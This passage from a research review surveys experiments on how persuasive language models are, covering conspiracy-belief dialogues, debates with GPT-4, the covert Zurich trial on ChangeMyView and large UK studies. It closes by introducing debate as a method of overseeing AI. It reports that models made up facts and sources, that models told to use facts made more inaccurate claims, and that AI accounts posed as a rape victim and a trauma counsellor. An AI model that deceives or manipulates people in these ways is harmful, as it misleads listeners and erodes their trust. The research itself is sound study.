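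A 2025 competition asked for systems that generate such questions about speeches in debates. Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025), in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, won with two small open models, one that wrote several candidate questions and another that selected the most relevant. The researchers wanted to encourage critical thinking in people who might otherwise accept a chatbot's answers too easily.

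The second model is again used as a judge, and it may choose a poor question. But a poor question usually does less damage than a wrong rating, because the reader can see that it is irrelevant and ignore it. A question about who employs the water chemist gives the reader a reason to find out, which a quality score of 0.8 would not.

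## First experiments on whether language models persuade people (2023 to 2025)

By the time DeepDebater appeared, other researchers, most of them outside computational argumentation, had spent more than two years measuring whether language models change people's minds.

The earliest of these studies used GPT-3. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes two from 2023. Elise Karinshak and colleagues found that people preferred GPT-3's pro-vaccination messages to messages written by humans, but the study collected ratings of effectiveness and didn't measure persuasion. Hui Bai and colleagues did measure persuasion, and found that GPT-3's messages affected readers' views of policies about as much as human-written messages did.

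### The basic design

In a typical experiment, participants first state their view of a claim on a numerical scale. A computer then randomly assigns each participant to a treatment group, which reads a message about the claim or discusses it, or to a control group, which reads or discusses something else. Afterwards everyone rates the claim again, and the researchers subtract the control group's average change from the treatment group's.

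Random assignment matters because people who choose to hear the other side may be unusually open-minded, as ChangeMyView's posters probably are. Asking for people's views before and after removes much of the noise from differences in where they started. But it may also lead participants to stick to their first answer for consistency, or to guess what the researchers hope to see and change their answer to please them.

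To compare a model with people, researchers add a group that a human tries to persuade. Some studies make this comparison without a control group, so they can show which persuader had more effect but not how large either effect was.

### Written arguments and conspiracy theories

Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness*, published in April 2024, compared arguments written by people with arguments written by five of the company's models. It used 56 claims on issues where few people have firm views, such as "emotional AI companions should be regulated". For each claim, three people each wrote a supporting argument of about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive writer. The models wrote arguments of the same length. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument and rated the claim again.

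Within each size class, newer models were more persuasive than older ones. The human arguments had the largest average effect, but the difference from Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, wasn't statistically significant.

The control group read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their answers. This is a weak control because readers have little reason to change their minds about such a fact, whereas someone with no settled view on AI companions might change their answer by a point just to be agreeable. The comparison between writers is more reliable, because any pressure to be agreeable applied to both.

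Anthropic gave the models four prompts, and the one that allowed them to invent facts and sources produced the most persuasive arguments overall. Readers apparently didn't check the claims. Anthropic also had models score the arguments' persuasiveness, but these scores didn't correlate well with the human results.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied conspiracy beliefs, which have a reputation for resisting evidence. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into a statement, and participants rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The 2,190 believers then had a three-round conversation with the model, knowing that it was an AI. In the treatment group, the model had each person's evidence and argued against the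 theory, while in the control group it discussed a neutral topic.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Treated participants' belief fell by about 20% of its starting level in both experiments, compared with 1% and 3% in the control groups. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change since the conversation. The 20% is the average fall in strength of belief, not the share of people who gave up their theory. In the first experiment, 27% of treated participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, so most still leaned towards believing their theory.

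The researchers also hired a professional fact-checker, who rated 99.2% of the model's checked claims true and the rest misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. They measured accuracy separately from persuasion, and the conversations scored well on both. That doesn't show that accuracy made the conversations persuasive, because no group talked to a model that argued from false claims. No group talked to a person either, so a well-informed and equally patient human might have done as well.

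### Debating a person or GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with people as debate opponents. Its 900 participants held ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a side and an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

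People who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent's side than people who debated a human without that data. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40% of people who debated a human ended up agreeing with their opponent, the odds would be 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. Raising them by 81% gives 1.21, or about 55% of people, which is a large effect but much smaller than "81%" may suggest. Neither GPT-4 without the data nor humans with it differed significantly from humans without it.

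The article originally concluded that personal data had made GPT-4 more persuasive. In September 2026, the researchers published an *Author Correction* (2026) because they had miscalculated the direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the data. The correction raised the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. GPT-4 with personal data still beat human opponents, but the experiment doesn't establish that the data helped.

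In every condition except personalised GPT-4, participants on average moved towards the side they had been arguing. Arguing for a position may strengthen a person's belief in it, so opponents probably had to overcome this effect. Longer arguments can't explain GPT-4's success, because its prompt limited it to a sentence or two per stage and the human debaters wrote more.

### Persuaders with money at stake

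In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for success, because people who earn a flat fee may not try very hard. An earlier version of the paper had a different title and listed Philipp Schoenegger as first author.

The main experiment had 1,242 participants. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each question, the persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer, assigned at random. The table shows how often quiz takers answered correctly.

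| | Alone | With a human persuader | With Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Claude persuaded people more effectively than the paid humans did, toward both correct and incorrect answers. Because the questions had correct answers, the study could show that the same persuader left people better or worse informed depending on its instructions, which a survey of opinions can't show.

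Claude's advantage didn't last. Quiz takers followed its suggestion about 13 percentage points more often than a human's on the first question, but the rate fell by about one point with each further question, mostly when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. People who stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments were less likely to follow it afterwards, which suggests they had learned to distrust it. An experiment with a single short conversation could miss this effect.

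In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was significantly more persuasive than people only when arguing for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because the human results came from the first experiment.

### Two percentiles from ChangeMyView

Two groups tested models on ChangeMyView, where posters award a delta to a reply that changes their view. Both groups reported percentiles, so their results look comparable.

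OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes a test conducted outside the forum. OpenAI collected old posts and persuasive human replies to them, then had models write new replies. Human evaluators read a post with one reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 ratings, OpenAI estimated that a randomly chosen model reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one about 80% to 90% of the time, and called this the 80th to 90th percentile. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* gives the same range for a later model. OpenAI said the test aimed to measure persuasiveness directly, but the evaluators hadn't written the posts, and nobody recorded whether the evaluators' own views changed.

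From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI replies on the live forum instead, without telling its users. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) summarises their results. The researchers randomly assigned each new post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post, and personalised ones also used details about the poster that a model had guessed from their posting history. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o trained on past replies that had won deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts and posted the one that a model judge picked in a knockout tournament.

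| | Replies that earned a delta | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 16.8% | 98th | 96th |
| Personalised | 18.0% | 99th | 98th |
| Trained on winning replies | 9.0% | 88th | 75th |
| Human replies | 2.7% | – | – |

The "experts" were regular users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. Personal details again made little difference.

GPT-4o's score at about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test measures something different from the AI's score at the 98th in Zurich. OpenAI compared single replies, while the Zurich team compared the AI's average success rate with each regular user's average. Averages vary much less than single replies, so a modest advantage in average success can put an AI above nearly everyone. This difference could explain some of the gap between the two scores, which Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals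 in lab settings*, takes as a sign that laboratory tests understate what models can do.

Applying OpenAI's formula to the Zurich deltas gives the generic AI replies a much lower percentile. In random pairs of one generic AI reply and one human reply, only the AI reply has a delta 16% of the time, and only the human reply has one 2% of the time. The rest are ties, nearly all because neither reply earned a delta. Splitting the ties equally gives the AI a score of 57%, which puts its replies at the 57th percentile, compared with the 98th under the other method.

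The tests also had different judges and compared the AI replies with different sets of human replies. OpenAI used replies already known to be persuasive, while the Zurich team used all direct replies. The models differed too. The Zurich team's generic and personalised replies came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and its replies from GPT-4o alone were the least successful.

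It is also hard to say how much of the gap between 17% and 3% is due to better arguments. The researchers randomised which AI reply a post received, but not whether it received an AI or a human reply. They dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because the posts had since been deleted. The AI accounts also claimed experiences that no AI could have had, and some posters may have changed their minds because of these invented stories.

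### Objections to the Zurich trial

The forum's moderators told users about the trial in April 2025. In *META* (2025), the CMV Mod Team said that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent and broken the forum's ban on undisclosed AI content. AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers had profiled posters from their posting histories and switched from the "values based arguments" in their approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again. The moderators argued that such trials harm whole communities as well as the people who receive the replies, and that publication would encourage more of them.

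The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked each comment for harm, and that posters on this forum ask for opposing arguments. They considered the subject important enough to justify breaking the rules. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval but warned the principal investigator. The university told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that the university later said the results would not be published and that it was investigating. Reddit's top lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical".

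The moderators pointed to OpenAI's test as proof that the researchers could have avoided a covert trial. But that test collected ratings, so it couldn't have shown how many people changed their minds. Salvi and colleagues' debates are a better example of an alternative, because they measured changes of view in people who had agreed to take part. A covert trial adds evidence about people who don't know they are being studied. The moderators considered even a well-designed covert trial unethical, so their objection doesn't depend on the value of that evidence.

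### No average difference from people

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined studies that directly compared models with human persuaders. The search, which ended in May 2025, found seven usable studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. Salvi's debates and the quiz experiment with Claude qualified, but Costello's study didn't because it had no human persuaders.

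Each result is a Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The average g was 0.02 in the models' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers on a ten-point scale typically varied by 2.5 points, a g of 0.02 would be a difference of 0.05 points.

The average difference in persuasiveness between models and people was near zero, but results varied between studies, and chance doesn't explain about 76% of that variation. The comparisons ranged from short GPT-3 messages about vaccines to live conversations with Claude about politics. Model, format and topic didn't explain the variation individually, but together they explained 82% of it. Conversations appeared more persuasive than single messages, and health appeared to be an easier subject than politics. But this analysis estimated six numbers from only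 12 results. It also made GPT-3 look more persuasive than GPT-4, which suggests that it may have been fitting noise, as Hölbling and colleagues warn.

The newest model in the analysis was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result applies to an early period. By October 2026, Linch could cite experiments in which newer models outperformed professional canvassers and expert debaters.

### What the experiments took from argument research

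The new studies had some links with the older field. Esin Durmus, the first author of Anthropic's study, had built the debate.org collection with Claire Cardie. Salvi and colleagues drew some of their debate topics from that collection, and their 2024 paper also discusses Project Debater. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) used an extended version of the debate.org data to test models as judges, and found that the models matched people at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

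The experimenters made little use of the field's measures of argument quality. The Zurich summary has 29 references, none on argument quality, although the system it describes used a model to choose the best of 16 arguments. Hölbling and colleagues cite O'Keefe's review of ratings, and they preferred measures of belief or behaviour where a study offered them. But two of their 12 comparisons use ratings of effectiveness, because Karinshak's study had no other measure.

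Researchers described the messages mostly by counting words. Salvi and colleagues used software that scores a text's "analytic" style from its vocabulary, and found that GPT-4 scored higher than people. Liu and colleagues measured length, emotional tone and three kinds of words that signal caution or conviction. When they considered all five features together, only words such as "completely" and "totally" accounted for a significant part of Claude's advantage. These counts measure how confident or formal a text sounds, but not whether its premises support its conclusion. Costello's fact-check came closer to measuring cogency, although a true premise can still be irrelevant or insufficient.

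These experiments therefore can't show whether the messages that changed the most minds were also the most cogent. Anthropic published its arguments along with the changes in readers' views, so researchers could ask experts to rate the same texts for cogency and compare the ratings with those changes. Only three people read each argument, which makes the individual results noisy, so a useful comparison would need ratings of many arguments.

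## Large experiments on why language models persuade (2025 and 2026)

Early experiments showed that language models can change people's minds, but few varied how a model argued, so researchers learned little from them about why the models were persuasive. From December 2024, researchers at several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran experiments large enough to compare many models and styles of argument. They also counted the factual claims in each conversation and checked their accuracy.

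### What made a model more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models that argued for a set position, and rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across conditions, people who chatted with a model ended up 9.4 points closer to its position than a control group. The table shows how much various changes added to this effect.

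| Change | Extra points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's basic training | 1.6 |
| Picking the most promising of several replies, for open models | 2.3 |
| The same, for models from leading companies | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.4 |

After a model's basic training on a huge amount of text, developers train it further to behave in particular ways. This stage, called post-training, seems to affect persuasiveness more than the model's size does. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were probably equally large, yet the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive, a bigger gain than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI hasn't explained what it changed between the versions, so researchers can't tell from this comparison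 which part of post-training made the difference.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. This predictor resembled an argument quality rater, but it learned from changes in people's stated views, whereas IBM's raters had said which arguments they would recommend to a friend. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them barely more persuasive.

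The researchers also tried eight instructions. A model told only "Be as persuasive as you can" moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two methods from research on human persuasion did worse than the plain instruction. One was moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and the other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging. A language model may carry out these methods badly, so the result doesn't show that they fail when people use them.

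Tailoring arguments to the listener's starting opinion, reasons and background never added more than one point to their persuasive effect, however the researchers did it. Bench-Capon's theory and the rhetorical view both suggest fitting an argument to its audience, but on these issues the same facts seem to have worked about equally well on different people.

A conversation was also about 3 to 3.6 points more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. The larger study could detect smaller differences, but sample size may not fully explain the disagreement, because 3 points isn't small compared with the 6 or 7 that a written message achieved.

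### More claims, and fewer of them accurate

A fact-checkable claim is a statement that someone could check, whether or not it is true. "Volunteers pulled 4,000 bottles out of the river" is one, and "this town deserves better" isn't. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions the researchers tested.

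A model with web search scored the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
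| Picking the most promising reply, for open models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating successful conversations, for open models | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |

The instruction to use facts also lowered the share of accurate claims, from 78% to 62% for the March version of GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments.

Inaccurate claims might themselves persuade people, or they might be a side effect of making more claims, since a model that has to keep producing facts may run out of true ones. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak. The data from all the conditions together are better evidence. They showed no detectable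 extra effect of inaccurate claims once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Co-author David Rand told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Anthropic's 2024 experiment had suggested the opposite, since its most persuasive prompt allowed the model to invent facts, but that study didn't separate the number of claims from their accuracy.

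Finally, the researchers estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instruction, training and personal information. Such a system would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start. It would make about 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition. A listener would therefore hear about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

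These checks cover only part of cogency. Accuracy bears on whether a premise is acceptable, although a listener may reasonably accept a plausible figure that turns out to be wrong. Nobody rated whether the claims were relevant to the conclusion or sufficient to support it, so a model arguing about a bottle ban could score 100% for accuracy with true but irrelevant facts about rivers.

### Elections, with and without facts

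In the *Science* experiments, the instruction to use facts could have worked either by adding facts or by changing a model's whole manner. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) took the facts away instead.

Their first experiment took place before the 2024 American presidential election. An AI system supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in three rounds of conversation with each of 2,306 people. Afterwards, the two groups' preferences differed by 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. According to The Star's *Studies* (2025), Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that a shift of 2 or 3 points is larger than the average effect of a political advertisement.

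Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland produced differences of about 10 points between groups that the AI pushed in opposite directions. If both sides were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 5 points. In Massachusetts, where voters were deciding whether to legalise psychedelic drugs, the difference was 22.7 points among people without extreme views. New information may matter more on a subject that people have thought about less, although these experiments also differed in other ways.

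In Canada and Poland, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to an AI that had instructions to avoid facts and evidence.

| Difference between the two sides' groups | Ordinary instructions | No facts |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

A referee of an earlier version of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) had objected, in the review file, that observing which strategies the AI used gave only correlational evidence. Random assignment addresses much of that objection. But the AI without facts also asked fewer thought-provoking questions and answered fewer objections in advance. Facts, questions and answers to objections therefore made the AI more persuasive together, and the experiment can't separate their effects. In Poland, withholding personal information made no significant difference, which agrees with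 the *Science* study.

### Answering objections

Lin and colleagues also had two models score each conversation for 27 persuasion strategies. Answering objections before the listener raised them was less common than giving facts, and less closely associated with persuasion. On the dialectical view, an argument is better if it answers likely objections, so this could be a case where a good argument persuades less. This result would also fit the finding by Rahwan and colleagues that people's confidence doesn't fully recover after they hear an objection and its answer.

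The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because the researchers didn't randomise this strategy by itself. A model may anticipate more objections when a person sounds sceptical, and sceptical people are harder to persuade. Lin and colleagues left direct replies to objections out of their analysis for this reason. Someone who raises many objections is probably unlikely to change their mind, so a model that answers them all would look unpersuasive even if each answer helped.

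Accuracy differed by candidate as well as by strategy. Claims supporting the right-leaning candidate were less accurate in all three countries, by 22.5 points out of 100 in the United States and by much less in Canada and Poland. A Perplexity model produced these scores, and in a separate check its ratings correlated at 0.79 with the average rating from three professional fact-checkers. But some of the scores reflect fairness as well as truth. A passage praising Harris's transparency got 0 out of 100 partly because it was "subjective and heavily biased". Another referee had asked whether such opinions could be checked as facts.

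### Against debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

If supplying information persuades people, a language model should have an advantage over any human who has to type. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The first three concerned ten UK policy positions. The researchers randomly assigned each listener to a human or an AI without saying which. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had instructions to use facts and evidence. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic.

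| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had at least reached the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

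The debaters, four of whom were former world champions, chose the ten issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid research and practised on real participants. The top four won prizes of £250 to £1,000, and every debater earned a bonus based on how persuasive they were relative to the AI. The AI was still more persuasive on average. Among listeners who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

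Even the best human persuaders seem to have been less persuasive than the AI. In the first two experiments, the AI's average effect was 13.9 points, and the highest estimate for any of the 275 human persuaders was 9.9. The human estimates were adjusted towards each person's group average because nobody held enough conversations for a precise score. Without that adjustment, three people's estimates were nominally higher than the AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16.

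These figures compare randomly assigned listeners with a control group, unlike the votes on Project Debater. They apply to live typed conversations between strangers. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and the debaters had trained in speaking.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old conversation. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and contained more claims, but they were only 1.0 point more persuasive, which wasn't a significant improvement. The AI still led by 4.1 points in the second experiment.

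The researchers then restricted the AI to roughly the speed and message length of a human debater. The models didn't follow instructions about length exactly, so the researchers adjusted the target each day with this formula:

target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of conversations completed. Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words and the model had averaged 61 by the halfway point. The new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5, or 41 words, which would bring the final average to 51.

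| | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 6.4 |
| Normal AI | 294 | under 1 | 6.5 |

The slowed AI and the coached debaters tied, with a difference of 0.0 points and a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Multiplying words per turn by the number of turns suggests that a listener read about 280 words from a debater, 350 from the slowed AI and 1,900 from the normal AI. The AI won only when it could write several times as much as its opponents. There is no sign that its individual messages were more persuasive than those of well-prepared experts.

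Slowing the AI also changed how people rated it. On 100-point scales, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people felt they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points. Feeling understood fell by 6.8 and enjoyment by 6.4, while ratings of how human the AI seemed rose by 7.5. Listeners judged the arguments to be weaker when they were shorter, which may also be why length predicted votes on debate-site arguments. But listeners' ratings of argument strength are closer to measuring effectiveness than cogency, so they can't show that the shorter arguments were logically worse.

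### How strong is the case for claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that the AI's advantage came from how much information it supplied. The normal AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Across 13 conditions, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in the average effect (R² = 0.89). The number of accurate claims explained only 75%, which suggests that inaccurate claims also helped to persuade.

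The R² of 0.89 describes averages, so it doesn't mean that claims explain 89% of why one listener changed their mind and another didn't. Reading it that way would be the reverse of the mistake O'Keefe described when he warned that correlations between individual people can mislead someone who wants to compare messages.

Thirteen points is also a small sample. If the conditions were a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval for R² would run from about 0.67 to 0.97 for all claims and from about 0.36 to 0.92 for accurate ones. One or two unusual conditions could plausibly produce the difference between the two R² values, though a proper test would have to account for the overlap between the two counts. Fact-checking errors could also lower the R² for accurate claims by making their count less precise. Among human persuaders alone, the R² was again 0.89, but that analysis seems to have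 included only four groups.

When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, no significant difference remained between humans and AI. This supports their explanation, although the two groups barely overlap in how many claims they made. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The slowed AI made about 12. If only the number of claims mattered, the slowed AI should have beaten the coached debaters, yet they tied. In the analysis that included the slowed AI, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for a given number of claims, though the difference wasn't quite significant. Each human claim may have counted for more, possibly because humans chose or explained their claims better.

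Slowing the AI isn't a clean test of claims either, because it changed the number of words, the number of claims, the waiting time and how human the AI seemed all at once. A better experiment would vary only the number of claims and keep length and speed the same. Some evidence does favour claims over length, since the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words when the researchers analysed both together. Confident words such as "completely" had helped to explain Claude's success in the earlier quiz experiment, but they didn't explain the AI's lead here, because it used fewer of them than the humans did.

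Even if claims are the cause, Hackenburg and colleagues leave open three explanations of how they work:

- Each claim may add a little support, so that the case builds up.
- A longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener.
- Listeners may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing what is in it.

The three explanations have very different implications for argument quality. Suppose a system defends the bottle ban with the cost of clearing up litter, the results of tap-water tests and the success of a ban elsewhere. On the first explanation, if each fact is true and relevant, together they may come closer to being sufficient for the conclusion, and a listener who is more convinced by all three is responding to cogency. On the second, the list works because different audiences care about different things, as Bench-Capon's theory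 would suggest. On the third, twenty irrelevant facts could persuade as well as twenty relevant ones, and the argument would be effective without being cogent. An experiment could test the third explanation by adding true but irrelevant claims to some conversations.

### Listeners who couldn't spot inaccurate claims

Whichever explanation is right, listeners didn't discount inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with listeners' impression that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Accurate and inaccurate claims were equally associated with listeners feeling they had learned a lot, and about equally associated with persuasion.

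This is harder to dismiss than the difference between R² values, because it rests on several measures that agree. It also casts doubt on the question Project Debater's audiences were asked about which side had enriched their knowledge. At least in these conversations, people could feel better informed after hearing false claims. However, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate.

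### Raising money for a charity

Participants can change a rating on a scale without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment used real money. People received a £1 bonus, talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of the bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

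Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave donated more. Donations of this size are a small sacrifice, but they involve real money.

The experiment provides less evidence about why the AI won. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, which are clearly relevant to whether someone should donate. But its largest advantages in listeners' ratings were in helping them plan how to act and in moving them step by step towards a commitment. The researchers also cite earlier work in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. The explanation that AI persuades by making more claims may therefore not extend from opinions to behaviour. The ratings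 can't settle this, because listeners rated the AI higher on all 14 questions, which may again reflect one general impression.

### What remained after ten months

In September 2026, the researchers contacted their listeners again, and 2,782 people from the three experiments on policy re-rated their views 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

| | Immediately | At follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
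|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders' effect | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

Most of the effect had gone, though the AI's effect was still detectable and 1.5 points larger than the human one. People who had talked to the AI about donating were given a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and were no more generous with it than those who had talked to a canvasser.

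Earlier follow-ups were shorter. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues calculated how much of each person's immediate change remained, and estimated that about a third of the effect they found in the US lasted more than a month. Directly comparing the two randomly assigned groups gave a similar estimate of 26%, but it wasn't statistically significant. Costello and colleagues found no significant fading of their effect on conspiracy beliefs after two months. Perhaps the political effects fade faster because people hear new arguments about taxes or elections more often than about a conspiracy theory they believe, but nobody has tested this.

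Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as inattention or as an attempt to please the researchers. That is convincing for the 1.9 points that lasted, but politeness could still explain part of the original 12.9, since a polite answer is the sort of change that would disappear. It is less likely to explain the AI's lead over humans, because any wish to please the researchers should have affected both groups.

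The researchers also considered whether the AI's long, fast messages had left people less time to think of objections. If so, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human one, because opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner. But the AI's effect kept at least as large a share of its initial size (14% compared with 5%). Both figures are uncertain, so this comparison is rough.

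### People argue back less with an AI

Listeners may also raise fewer objections because they see no point in arguing with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A language model argued against every participant's opinion, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

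In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that this gave people less reason to defend their own views. People might be quicker to defend a political belief than a preference about exercise, so the effect could be smaller on the issues in the larger experiments.

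This matters for the dialectical view of quality, because a conversation tests an argument only if somebody raises objections to it. A resident might think of emergencies while an AI argues for a bottle ban. If the resident doesn't mention them, the AI never has to offer the exemption or admit that it has no answer. In Dung's terms, the argument remains accepted because nobody added the objection to the graph as an attack.

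Participants in the election experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so a tendency to argue less with an AI could have contributed to the results. This is a less obvious explanation for the AI's win over the debaters because nobody told those listeners whether their partner was human, although a 294-word reply in under a second is a strong clue. Slowing the AI made it seem more human, so listeners may have argued with it more. That may account for some of the persuasiveness it lost, rather than the fact that it made fewer claims.

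## Debate as a way to oversee AI, and judges who can be persuaded (2018 to 2026)

If listeners don't argue back against an AI, another AI could do it for them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. Developers often train a model by rewarding the answers that people rate highly, which works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. A person who would never find a subtle flaw in a long answer might still understand the flaw once somebody pointed it out.

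In the proposed game, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. Each system tries to maximise its chance of winning. Both may give the same answer, so neither system has to defend a falsehood, as people often must in school debates. The debates are needed only for training, and afterwards the system can answer without one.

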